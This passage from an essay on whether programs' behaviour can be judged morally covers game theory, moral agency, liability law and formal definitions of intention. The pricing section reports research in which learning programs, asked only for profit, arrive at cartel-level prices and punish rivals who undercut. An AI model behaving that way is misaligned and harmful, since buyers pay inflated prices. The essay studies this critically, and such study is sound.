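Joyce doesn't insist on every item, because he thinks our idea of morality is somewhat indeterminate. Tit for Tat has none of them. Its rule is inescapable only in the sense that the program can't break it, whereas moral demands are inescapable in the sense that they still apply to people who break them.

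This is a good reason not to say that a program with a high eigenmoses score has a morality. It is a weaker reason not to evaluate the program's moves, because an agent might be open to moral judgement without making moral judgements. Huck Finn's moral judgement is that he should turn Jim in, and we admire him for ignoring it. A person who had never made a moral judgement could still treat someone badly. Joyce's supporters can fairly reply that Huck and this imaginary person are capable of moral judgement, and that nobody has given an example of right or wrong conduct by something without that capacity.

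### Equal shares and the sense of justice

Critics raised a related complaint against the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who used evolutionary game theory to explain our sense of justice. In this theory, strategies that earn more become more common. Skyrms's main example is a bargaining game from the mathematician John Nash. Two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything.

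With three possible demands, a player receives these shares:

| Player's demand | Partner demands 1/3 | Partner demands 1/2 | Partner demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1/3** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **1/2** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **2/3** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A newcomer who demands a third gets only a third, and one who demands two thirds gets nothing, so neither can spread. Skyrms found that populations that start from random mixtures of strategies reach this equal division more often than any other result.

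Populations don't always reach equal shares, though. Suppose that half the population demands a third and the other half demands two thirds. The modest players always get 1/3. The greedy players get 2/3 when they meet a modest player and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average 1/3. A newcomer who demands half gets half from the modest players and nothing from the greedy ones, averages 1/4, and dies out. The same process that produces equal shares can therefore keep a population permanently divided into greedy and modest players.

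How often equal division wins depends on the details of the model. In *Game theoretic explanations and the evolution of justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Górny modelled the same game and found that Skyrms's account holds up under certain kinds of variation but does less well in other respects.

The more basic complaint, made by both D'Arms and Philip Kitcher, is that the model at best explains why players demand half. It does not explain why people with a sense of justice also think that they ought to demand no more than half, and resent anyone who takes more. A player in the model consists only of a demand, so one that asked for half because it thought this fair would be the same player as one that asked for half out of habit.

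Skyrms's defenders could add behaviour to the model, such as giving up some of one's own share to punish greedy players. This would bring the model closer to human life, where people enforce their norms as well as follow them. It would not satisfy the critics, who can object that the players punish without intention, just as they make demands without intention. As noted earlier, Tit for Tat can retaliate without resentment.

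The complaint matters less for evaluating programs than it does for Skyrms, who set out to explain a sense of justice and so needs players who have one or are developing one. A division can be fair even if neither party has a concept of fairness. A machine that cuts a cake into equal slices for children with equal claims has divided it fairly. But someone has to supply the information that their claims are equal. If one player had baked the cake and the other had only turned up to eat it, equal shares might be unfair, even though the table would be the same.

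### Moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. A zombie cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz's moral zombie gives to charity, insults people and betrays them just as we do, but never feels empathy or guilt. She thinks today's algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the work they do, such as selecting job candidates, and that neither can be a moral agent.

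She argues that one has to know what pain feels like to understand what it means to hurt someone. We imagine how an action will affect others, and the memory of our own pain or pleasure moves us. In her view, a thing that can't feel can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons. At most it has "items on a list", perhaps with a number beside each for its weight. That would accurately describe a program that calculated its partners' eigenmoses scores before each move.

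If a person asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, Véliz is not sure that it has responded to the reason the person gave. She therefore rejects part of Moor's scale and argues that an explicit ethical agent must also be a full, conscious one.

Véliz also argues that an unfeeling program can only follow substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot to avoid causing suffering might instruct it not to make people cry. The robot would then not vaccinate children, because vaccinations make them cry. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but other exceptions would be missing. Tit for Tat has a similar weakness. It treats its partner's last move as a sign of how the partner deserves to be treated, so it retaliates equally against accidental and deliberate defections. People rely on signs too, including tears, but they can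 often tell when a sign has misled them because they have some grasp of what it was a sign of.

Semler replies that this understanding need not come from feeling. A being that had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what people do. This would be enough for the being to know its obligations. Conscious people often have to rely on this sort of knowledge too. Having been sad isn't enough to know what depression is like, and nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but we can understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer.

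Véliz anticipates part of this. She agrees that a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, and says that some experience of pain and pleasure is enough. Semler answers that if so little experience is enough to understand such different kinds of suffering, then the understanding must come mostly from reasoning, and Véliz needs to explain why any experience is necessary. Perhaps she could say that we need some experience to know what we are reasoning about. Someone who has felt warmth can work out roughly what a furnace would feel like, but someone who has never felt any temperature may have nothing to start from. Semler admits that her own claim is partly speculative, because no existing being understands morality without being conscious.

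Véliz and Semler both discuss psychopaths, who feel little guilt or sympathy but can be highly intelligent. Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence doesn't lead to moral agency without the right emotions. They do feel pain and pleasure, but she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not sufficient. Semler thinks that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, and that if they aren't, the cause may be their difficulty in governing their own behaviour rather than their lack of feeling. Both explanations fit the example, so it doesn't settle much.

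Semler's imaginary zombie could explain why what it did was wrong and offer to compensate its victim. If such a creature existed, refusing to call it a moral agent would need a justification. Tit for Tat can do neither, so even if Semler is right about zombies, his argument doesn't support calling Tit for Tat a moral agent.

### What the author has settled

Many people's first objection to judging a program is that it only does what someone programmed it to do. Himma argues that this matters because a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely, and an agent hasn't chosen its behaviour if something else directly causes it. If one person injects another with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the second person hasn't freely chosen what he does in his rage.

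As it stands, this doesn't quite fit a program. Rapoport wrote Tit for Tat before the tournament and took no part in its matches. The program and its partner's last move directly caused each move. Because Rapoport didn't know which partners the program would meet, he chose its rule but not its individual moves.

In Véliz's version of the objection, programs depend on others for their goals, and no reason could ever convince them to change those goals. If a chess program could object to chess, it could at least switch itself off in protest. Véliz also considers the algorithms that help some American colleges sell poor-quality degrees at high prices. These algorithms find customers by looking for people in the poorest postal districts who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Such an algorithm can't wonder whether it is right to prey on these people, or decide to do other work.

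One answer is that programs now learn many of the rules they follow, which their authors used to write. Suppose we reward two copies of a learning program for their long-run points, and train one against Always Cooperate and the other against Tit for Tat. The first can earn 5 points a round by always defecting, and will probably learn to do so. The second earns 1 point a round in the long run if it always defects and 3 if it always cooperates, so it may well learn to cooperate. Their author wrote the same code for both, and may not have known what either would do.

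This refutes the claim that a programmer settles everything a program does, but it doesn't fully answer Véliz. The programmer still decided that points were what mattered, and neither copy can judge whether points are worth having. An agent can also be unpredictable to its maker without being free. The person who injected the drug, for example, may have had no idea what the angry man would do.

People, like the two programs, didn't choose their starting points. A person's character comes from her genes and upbringing, so if outside causes are enough to rule out moral conduct, they rule out hers. Defenders of the programming objection therefore need to identify a difference between the two kinds of cause. They might say that an upbringing leaves a person able to consider reasons, while the drug removes this ability and no program has ever had it. This seems right for Tit for Tat, but then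 the problem is that it can't consider reasons, which would still be true if its code had come together by accident.

Defenders of this view might instead say that it matters whether the causes of an agent's conduct include somebody else's plan. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess who assembles a human embryo so that the man it becomes will perform a certain deed thirty years later. Some people feel that he isn't responsible for the deed, although he weighs his reasons as carefully as anyone else. Others find it hard to see why he should be less responsible than a man who grew from an identical embryo formed by chance.

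Gudmunsen argues that designed systems generally aren't autonomous and so can't be responsible, although some special kinds of design might avoid the problem. He suggests that the most promising way to get an artificial moral agent would be to let one evolve. This would help if the problem with a designed program is that it serves someone else's purposes, because natural selection has no purposes. But an evolved program doesn't choose its own rule any more than a designed one does, so evolution wouldn't help if that is the problem.

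### Whether the case holds for AI systems in 2026

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) include the programming objection in a broader argument. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, they argue that the AI systems of the time lacked even basic agency, which they define as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment. They use the same three criteria as Floridi and Sanders (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) but interpret them much more strictly. In their view, a bacterium that swims towards food has basic agency, but a language model does not, because the model works within objectives that people set in advance, does not learn from its experiences as they happen, and has no body through which to engage with the world.

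They also deny that these systems had full autonomy, which requires an agent to set its own goals, choose among worthwhile options and reflect critically on its values. To show why the options matter, they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit, whose only choice is whether to drink his drop of water now or later. A player in the prisoner's dilemma has little more choice, with two moves and no way to leave the game, but this is equally true when the player is a person.

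On their account, a moral agent is an agent that moral requirements can and should guide. It follows that current systems lack moral agency, though they don't argue for this separately. They leave open that a future system without consciousness could be a moral agent in a limited sense, if it could weigh competing ethical principles across a wide range of new situations.

Some of their reasons no longer fit current systems very well. They describe language models as fundamentally reactive and unable to adjust to new contexts. By late 2026, developers routinely run such models as agents that work on a task for hours, use other software, check the results and try something else when a plan fails. The underlying network usually does not change after training, so the point about learning still has some force, but such a system does adapt while it works. It also sets itself many smaller goals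 that nobody programmed, though the overall task comes from a user.

Other reasons don't depend on when they were made. Formosa and colleagues say that a system's values come from its training, and that it can't authentically revise them. A newer model may write a searching criticism of its own values, but the two sides disagree about whether that counts as reflecting on them, and better performance won't settle the disagreement. Formosa and colleagues compare current systems with people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. This comparison supports their view that the systems aren't autonomous, but it doesn't support denying them moral agency, since people with oppressive upbringings can still act rightly or wrongly.

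It is also unclear why a bacterium's goal should be its own when a program's is not, since natural selection gave the bacterium its goal. Their answer seems to be that the bacterium is keeping itself alive. Tit for Tat may spread or die out in an evolutionary tournament, but none of its moves is aimed at its own survival. This may be a good reason to call the bacterium an agent and Tit for Tat a mere mechanism, but it has no obvious connection with right and wrong, because nobody thinks that the bacterium behaves well when it finds food.

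## The view that the behaviour can be judged but only people are answerable

A program can be morally significant without being a moral agent. Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, calls computer systems "moral entities" because people design them to behave in certain ways and the resulting behaviour can help or harm someone. She rejects both the claim that computers are moral agents and the claim that morality applies only to the people who use them.

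### Johnson's moral entities

Johnson starts from the standard account of action, in which an agent's mental states cause its outward behaviour. In her version, these states must include an "intending to act", and the behaviour must affect someone who can benefit or suffer from it. She thinks computers plausibly meet every condition except the one about mental states. A program's internal states cause its output, and that output may switch off a life-support machine. But she denies that these internal states are mental, and says that even if they were, the program would have no intending to act. Suppose John and Jack both believe Mary is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both have a gun within reach. Only John shoots. The difference is that he formed an intending to act, which Johnson says came from his freedom.

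This is the weakest part of her argument. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, and when others suggest that learning programs might be free in the same way, she answers that we have no way of knowing. That is a reason to withhold judgement, but she concludes that computers can never be moral agents. She could drop the word "never" without changing the rest of her view.

According to Johnson, programs differ from stones because they have intentionality, by which she means that their designers have set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. A search engine turns typed words into a list of pages because somebody built it to do that. A stone also responds when we push it, but nobody designed it. Whenever a computer does something, Johnson finds three things involved: the designer's intentions, the user's intentions and the behaviour built into the machine. We can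 examine any of them morally.

Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded. Johnson therefore thinks it would be a mistake to treat the explosion like a rockfall.

Rapoport designed Tit for Tat, and Axelrod used it in his tournament. On Johnson's view, the program's defection in round two is part of something these two men did, and we can evaluate its part without pretending it acted alone. The same is true of a toaster, though, so calling something a moral entity doesn't tell us whether its behaviour is worth evaluating.

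### Moral factors, empty agency and appearances

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, also wants to judge artefacts without calling them agents. Johnson and Thomas Powers had argued in 2004 that even a speed bump is a moral agent, because it is directed at cars and enforces a moral rule. Brey replies that the intentions belong to the designers and traffic planners, not to the speed bump. He calls the speed bump a "moral factor", his term for anything that helps bring about a morally good or bad result.

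Moral factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. If the principle is that people should drive safely, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, and a pothole that slows drivers down is an accidental positive one. Oil on the road is a negative factor, and is intentional only if somebody spilled it on purpose. When an error makes two copies of Tit for Tat take turns defecting, their rule is an accidental negative factor, because it prolongs a conflict that Rapoport presumably didn't want.

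Brey calls the study of such arrangements of people and things structural ethics. It leads to redesign, but we can also argue with people, and only they bear responsibility. He thinks, for example, that a computer network that gives extra bandwidth to some users at random is less just than one that treats all users equally. We can agree without looking for someone to blame. But a pothole can also be a positive moral factor, so Brey's categories don't by themselves let us judge more than results.

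In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues want to keep the term "moral agent" for people. They list eight candidates for responsibility when a machine-learning system harms someone: the system, its users, the managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithm. Calling the system a moral agent that can't be responsible doesn't help us choose among the others, and may excuse some of them too early. They conclude that moral agency is an empty concept without responsibility, since an avalanche or a chainsaw can also kill people and we don't call either of them moral.

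Fritz and colleagues are right to worry about excuses, but "empty" is too strong. If a hospital pump gives a patient ten times the correct dose, we can say that the pump did the wrong thing before we know whether the nurse or the manufacturer was at fault. That judgement is informative even before anyone is held responsible. It doesn't require us to call the pump an agent, so Fritz and colleagues' advice about that word still seems sound.

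Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, argues that we never have direct access to other people's minds, and that even courts have to judge defendants by how they appear. If a robot appeared to have free will and to understand morality, we could justifiably hold the robot itself "virtually" responsible, whatever was going on inside it. He thought the robots of 2009 didn't appear this way, so people should blame the users and designers when something went wrong.

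In practice this view matches Johnson's about existing machines, but his argument from appearances works poorly for short programs, whose code anyone can read. Basing responsibility on appearances could also let a company shift some of the blame to its product by making the product seem more human.

### How the law judges conduct without finding a state of mind

Courts often have to judge people without knowing what they were thinking. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) describes two ways the law does this. One is to ascribe an intention. If someone knows that an act is substantially certain to injure another person and does it anyway, American tort law treats him as having wanted the injury.

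The other is to apply an objective standard of conduct. In negligence law, the standard is the care a reasonable person would have taken. A driver may believe she is driving safely and still be negligent if a reasonable driver would have slowed down.

Ayres and Balkin think AI programs have no intentions of their own. They want the law to presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do, and to require reasonable care from the people who design and use them. Otherwise, where liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by giving the job to a program. They also argue that replacing a human agent with a program shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care. For example, a firm that uses a program to manage clients' money would owe them the same loyalty and care as a firm that uses human advisers.

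The law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual state of mind. An American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This protects free speech, since people might keep quiet if they could lose a lawsuit over an honest mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no such liberty to protect. Still, the people who build programs have liberty that needs protecting, and they might abandon useful work if they were liable for every bad output, which is one reason to require reasonable care from them instead of perfect results.

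Sometimes the law would measure the designers' conduct rather than the program's behaviour. Suppose that someone asks a language model what crimes a man has committed, and it invents a list. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model like a badly designed product, rather than like a careless journalist who should have checked the facts. They would ask whether its designers had chosen the training material carefully, tested for such errors, filtered the output and warned users. The false list shows that something went wrong, but the standard applies to what the designers did.

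Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. When he claimed the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him. The tribunal could find the advice misleading without deciding whether the chatbot had meant anything by it.

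Other legal scholars dispute the comparison with human agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) objects that software doesn't become a legal agent by acting like one, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents under common law. The objection does little to weaken Ayres and Balkin's view, because they hold people and companies responsible and could describe the program as a risky tool.

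*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a harder problem for objective standards. It warns that AI agents, perhaps billions of them, may make rapid decisions that are each harmless but destructive in combination. Every decision could pass a test of reasonable care if each were judged separately. Pricing programs raise a similar problem with only two sellers.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

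Suppose that two sellers share 100 buyers, each of whom will pay up to €10 for something that costs the sellers €4. Each seller charges either €10 or €8. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, or divide equally if the prices are the same. The sellers' profits in each round are:

| | Rival charges €10 | Rival charges €8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges €10** | €300 each | seller €0, rival €400 |
| **Seller charges €8** | seller €400, rival €0 | €200 each |

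This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging €10. If both sellers cooperate, the buyers pay €1,000 a round instead of €800, and the sellers gain the extra €200 between them.

Two copies of Tit for Tat would charge €10 in every round, and both sellers would count as perfectly good under Singer-Clark's scores, because the buyers aren't players. If we add the 100 buyers as players who cooperate with everyone, and count the high price as defection against them, each seller scores about −1.04 under eigenmoses for every 1 that a buyer scores, even though the sellers treat each other as before. (With only one buyer, the scores never settle.) So "cooperate" is not a moral term by itself, as Axelrod's example of two firms with high prices already suggested.

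Economists have studied whether programs would learn to cooperate in this way without being instructed to. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which learning programs repeatedly set prices against one another. Each program could choose from 15 prices, remembered only the previous round's prices, and could communicate with its rival only through its own prices.

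The programs used a standard method called Q-learning. A program keeps a table of numbers, Q(*s*, *p*), each of which estimates the long-run profit from charging price *p* in situation *s*, where the situation is the set of prices that the sellers charged in the previous round. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as time goes on. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it charged:

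new Q(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *p*) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q(*s*′, *p*′)]

Here α determines how quickly new experience replaces old estimates, δ is the weight on future profits, and the last term is the best estimate available in the new situation *s*′. The formula has no term for cooperation, punishment or the rival's interests.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0%, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100%, the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopolist. Two sellers typically reached 70% to 90%, and averaged about 85% in the main version of the experiment. The average fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

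High prices alone wouldn't show that the programs had learned to cooperate, because the programs might have failed to discover that undercutting was profitable. Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back towards their old level. This retaliation usually made the original cut unprofitable. The programs had learned to punish undercutting and then forgive it, which makes them more like Tit for Tat than Grudger.

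We should be careful about applying this result to real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, and they faced the same demand and few rivals throughout. A real seller would probably have to train its program in a simulation first, and what the program learned might not carry over to a market with different competitors. The experiment does show that a program can learn such a strategy when its author has asked only for profit.

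### The law's demand for an agreement

If two shop managers met and agreed to charge €10, they would break competition law in most countries. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and European Union law requires an agreement or a concerted practice between firms. If each manager instead watches the other's prices and independently decides not to undercut them, neither breaks these rules. Courts have good reason to allow this, since they can hardly order a business to ignore how competitors will react when it sets its prices.

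This makes it difficult to apply the law to the behaviour that Calvano and colleagues found. Two sellers could each buy a learning program, never contact each other, and end up charging the prices that an illegal cartel would have chosen. Buyers would lose just as much, but there would be no agreement. Ayres and Balkin's proposal would help only partly, because even if we presume that each program intended its high price, two people who independently intend the same thing haven't agreed to do it.

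The law is clearer when competitors use the same software. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords shared private information through its rent-setting program and so avoided competing with one another. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage accepted limits on its use of competitors' private data without admitting wrongdoing. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing software that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids using such software as part of a conspiracy, or pressing another business to adopt the recommended price. Both measures address information or software that competitors share, so they do little about separate programs that learn from public prices.

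A legislature could instead require sellers to test their pricing programs and withdraw any that punish undercutting. This standard would be objective because it would depend on how the program behaves and how carefully the seller checked it. Regulators would also have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since a shop that matches a rival's discount may only be trying to keep its customers.

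### When nobody intended or foresaw the result

Johnson considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them, and learns better ways of breaking in. Eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She thinks they are still answerable, because they took a risk by releasing something they didn't fully understand. Her example is easy because the program was harmful from the start, whereas a seller who asks a program to make a profit is making an ordinary request.

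Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that every learning system starts with a goal people have chosen. People also choose the training data, decide where to use the system, give it instructions and monitor it afterwards. Hilbert would grade each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how far they could have foreseen the kind of harm that resulted. He compares the designer to someone who makes a six-sided die. The maker chooses the number of sides but not which number comes up, and should warn people if rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage.

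On this account, a seller who installs a learning program today has less excuse than one who installed one before economists showed what such programs can do. To hold either seller answerable, it is enough that high prices sustained by retaliation were a foreseeable kind of result, even if the exact prices were not.

Hilbert also claims that in existing systems the chain of human intentions never breaks. Even if this is true, it proves less than he suggests, because a chain of intentions also connects parents to what their children do at forty, and we rarely hold the parents responsible for that. His account depends mostly on foreseeability. If nobody could have foreseen a kind of harm, tracing it back through a series of innocent decisions won't reveal anyone at fault.

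People can be answerable, in the sense of owing compensation, without deserving blame. Strict liability makes a person or company pay for certain harms without proof of carelessness, and Hilbert also suggests shared funds like the one that compensates Americans for vaccine injuries. About 60% of that fund's awards come from settlements in which the government has not found that the vaccine caused the injury.

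When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it may be hard to say even who should pay for the damage. In *Is My Car Evil?*, Barbetta discusses the political theorist Jane Bennett's account of the 2003 North American blackout, which affected 45 million people. Bennett attributes it to many small causes, including human omissions, growing demand and deregulation, and denies that any one of them was responsible. Barbetta warns that if we spread responsibility over everything involved, the word loses its meaning. Bennett answers that we can look for the sources of a harm without assigning blame.

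Suppose two pricing programs learn to raise a price from €8 to €10, and nobody intended this or could have foreseen it. The outcome is bad for buyers. But a late frost that ruined half the harvest might cause the same rise, so we need to ask whether judging the programs' behaviour adds anything to judging the outcome.

Judging the behaviour adds information about what would happen in other circumstances. If a seller cuts its price, the programs will retaliate, whereas the frost won't respond. The retaliation also shows that a judgement of behaviour can differ from a judgement of the outcome. While both programs are charging €8, buyers save €200 a round, so the immediate outcome is good for them. But the retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable, which keeps the price at €10 most of the time. Someone who looked only at the results of the €8 rounds would therefore approve of behaviour that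 harms buyers in the long run.

A sceptic could say much the same about a brake that fails only in the rain. It is defective even on a dry day, because of what it would do in the wet, but nobody accuses it of wrongdoing. The comparison is fair, because in both cases we judge how a thing tends to behave against a standard that people have chosen. The standard for the pricing programs concerns what sellers owe to buyers, which is a moral question. We can therefore criticise more than the outcome, but we haven't shown that the programs did anything morally wrong.

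The judgement also matters for what people do next. Until the sellers discover how their programs behave, they may have a complete excuse. If they find out and leave the programs running because the profits are good, they are more like the worker in Anscombe's example, who learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping.

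## Whether a program can have an intention

Much of the case against judging programs morally relies on the premise that they have no intentions. This is easy to accept for Tit for Tat but harder to assess for programs that learned their rules or that estimate what a partner will do. Several researchers have proposed definitions of intention precise enough to apply to any of these programs.

### Agents and devices

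Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. A device explanation gives a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". An agent explanation gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually choose whatever serves that goal best. The observer starts by giving each kind of explanation a probability of one half, works out how likely each makes the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule:

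P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose Tit for Tat plays 21 rounds against a random partner and, after its opening move, responds to ten cooperations and ten defections. The observer considers devices that react only to the partner's last move. Each device has one fixed probability of cooperating after a cooperation and another after a defection, and the observer treats all values of these probabilities as equally likely. Such a device has a 1/11 chance of cooperating after all ten cooperations and a 1/11 chance of defecting after all ten defections, as Tit for Tat does. The opening move has a probability of 1/2, so the whole record has a probability of 1/2 × 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/242, under the device explanation.

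Suppose the observer considers only one possible goal for an agent, which is to score points. The best move against a random partner is always to defect, but Tit for Tat defects in only 10 of the 21 rounds. Even though Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to make mistakes at an unknown rate, the record has a probability of only about 1 in 7.8 million under the agent explanation. The odds are therefore about 32,000 to 1 in favor of Tit for Tat being a device.

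The result depends heavily on the list of goals. If the observer adds the goal of copying the partner and gives it half the weight, the agent explanation is favored 5.5 to 1, because Tit for Tat serves that goal perfectly. But the observer could also add a device that copies the partner and sometimes makes mistakes, which would make the odds roughly even. A longer match wouldn't help decide between them, because the goal of copying and the rule of copying predict the same moves. Orseau and colleagues call the thermostat a borderline case for the same reason, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

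Their example at the other extreme is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose good moves without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, but saying that it wants to win at Go takes only a few words. On this approach, a program can have a goal even if it never looks ahead.

### Which results an action is for

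Even if we know an agent's goal, we may not know which results of an action it was trying to bring about. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention for an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent intends an action if it has at least one alternative and no alternative has a higher expected utility. It intends to affect a result if some alternative would be at least as good once we hold that result fixed as the action would have left it. When the agent acts for several results together, we hold fixed the smallest set of results that meets this condition, so side effects are excluded.

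Under their definition, what a person intended depends on which alternatives we consider. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was not working at all, he intended both results. If everyone expected him to take another job, which paid the same and would have pleased his parents, he intended only to impress his girlfriend.

The requirement of two available actions is harder to apply to programs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an epileptic doesn't intend a seizure, because nothing else was possible. The rules of the prisoner's dilemma give Tit for Tat two moves in every round, but its code allows only one of them after any given history. If we go by the code, Tit for Tat never intends a move, but neither does any other deterministic program, including one that calculates the points each move would earn before choosing. The requirement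 therefore can't explain why that program seems to have a better claim to intentions than Tit for Tat.

### The guaranteed-outcome test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if a different action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still want to start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

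The formal version is about policies, which for our purposes are strategies. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and *U* the agent's utility. The agent intends an outcome if, for some π′,

expected *U* under π ≤ expected *U* under π′ with the outcome fixed as π would have left it

As before, the fixed outcomes must be the smallest set that satisfies the condition.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention counts only outcomes that the program believes it can affect, which corrects an odd result of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition. Suppose a program recommends videos to maximise the time a user spends watching, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. On the earlier definition, the program intends the user to "watch" only while asleep, because that is the best outcome for it, even though it can't make anyone fall asleep.

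We often don't know a program's utility function, or whether it has one. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural definition, in which a program intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make it change its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree for a program that always adopts the best policy for its circumstances and changes policy only when it gains by doing so.

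### Cooperating in order to be repaid

The test can be applied by hand to check whether a player cooperates in order to be repaid. In a game that continues after each round with probability 0.9, a player whose partner is Grudger earns 30 points on average if it always cooperates and 14 if it always defects, as calculated earlier. If repayment is guaranteed, so that the partner cooperates in every round whatever the player does, always cooperating still earns 30 points on average, but always defecting now earns 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. A player that maximises its points and knows about the guarantee will therefore defect, which shows that it had been cooperating in order to be repaid.

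The partner also earned 30 points from the original arrangement. If we guarantee the partner those points but leave it free to retaliate, the player will still cooperate, so the partner's gain was a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an agent no praise for a result it didn't intend, so the player would get no credit for benefiting its partner. This is close to what Kant said about the shopkeeper. But they allow blame for unintended results, so a player that exploits Always Cooperate could be to blame for its partner's loss without intending it.

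Tit for Tat, by contrast, makes the same moves if we replace Grudger with Always Cooperate, so by the behavioural version it wasn't cooperating in order to be repaid. It doesn't defect in order to deter its partner either, because each move depends only on the partner's previous move. A guarantee that its partner would behave better in future wouldn't change what it does.

The utility version gives the opposite answer about repayment if we use points as Tit for Tat's utility. Tit for Tat earns 30 points against Grudger, and Always Defect would earn 50 if repayment were guaranteed. If Always Defect is the only alternative we consider, the condition holds, and Tit for Tat counts as intending to be repaid. But this shows only that a player who wanted points would have had a reason to switch. Tit for Tat wouldn't switch, even though it would give up 20 points by staying as it is. The two versions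 don't have to agree for such a player, and the behavioural answer is more believable.

### A rule that never chose

The utility version compares an agent's policy with others that the agent could have followed. Tit for Tat is itself a policy and did not choose among policies, but Rapoport, who submitted it, did. If he wanted points, and had known that every other entry would cooperate regardless, he would have done better to submit Always Defect. So the claim that Tit for Tat cooperates in order to be repaid may well be true of Rapoport's reason for entering it. The claim can't be read even this way when a strategy spreads by natural selection, because nobody selected it for a reason.

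A program can pass the test even though a person wrote every line of it. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) included such a program in the tournaments they report in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Their Bayesian player assigns a probability to each of four hypotheses about its partner's strategy: Tit for Tat, Grudger, Always Cooperate and Always Defect. It updates these probabilities after every move and plays the best response to the most likely strategy. If that is Tit for Tat and the match is likely to be long, the best response is to cooperate, because the partner's future cooperation depends on it. If it is Always Cooperate, the best response is to defect, because the partner will cooperate anyway.

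To test how the Bayesian player responds to a guaranteed outcome, we would have to set its probabilities directly. It can't discover the guarantee by watching its partner, because while it is cooperating, three of its four hypotheses predict the same moves. We can draw conclusions from a player's failure to respond only if the player can register that the outcome is assured. Tit for Tat has no way to register this, as anyone can confirm by reading its code. Unlike Tit for Tat, the Bayesian player chooses using an estimate of what its own moves will lead to.

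### Programs that learned from rewards

A program that learned to cooperate is harder to classify. Suppose we train a Q-learning program, the kind used in the pricing experiments, against Tit for Tat, with each round's payoff weighted at 0.9 times the one before. After a round of mutual cooperation, a fully trained program's estimate of its total payoff from cooperating is 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. Its estimate for defecting is 29.3. It would get 5 points at once and nothing in the next round, when it cooperates and Tit for Tat retaliates. Mutual cooperation would then resume, adding 0.81 × 30, or 24.3, after the two-round delay.

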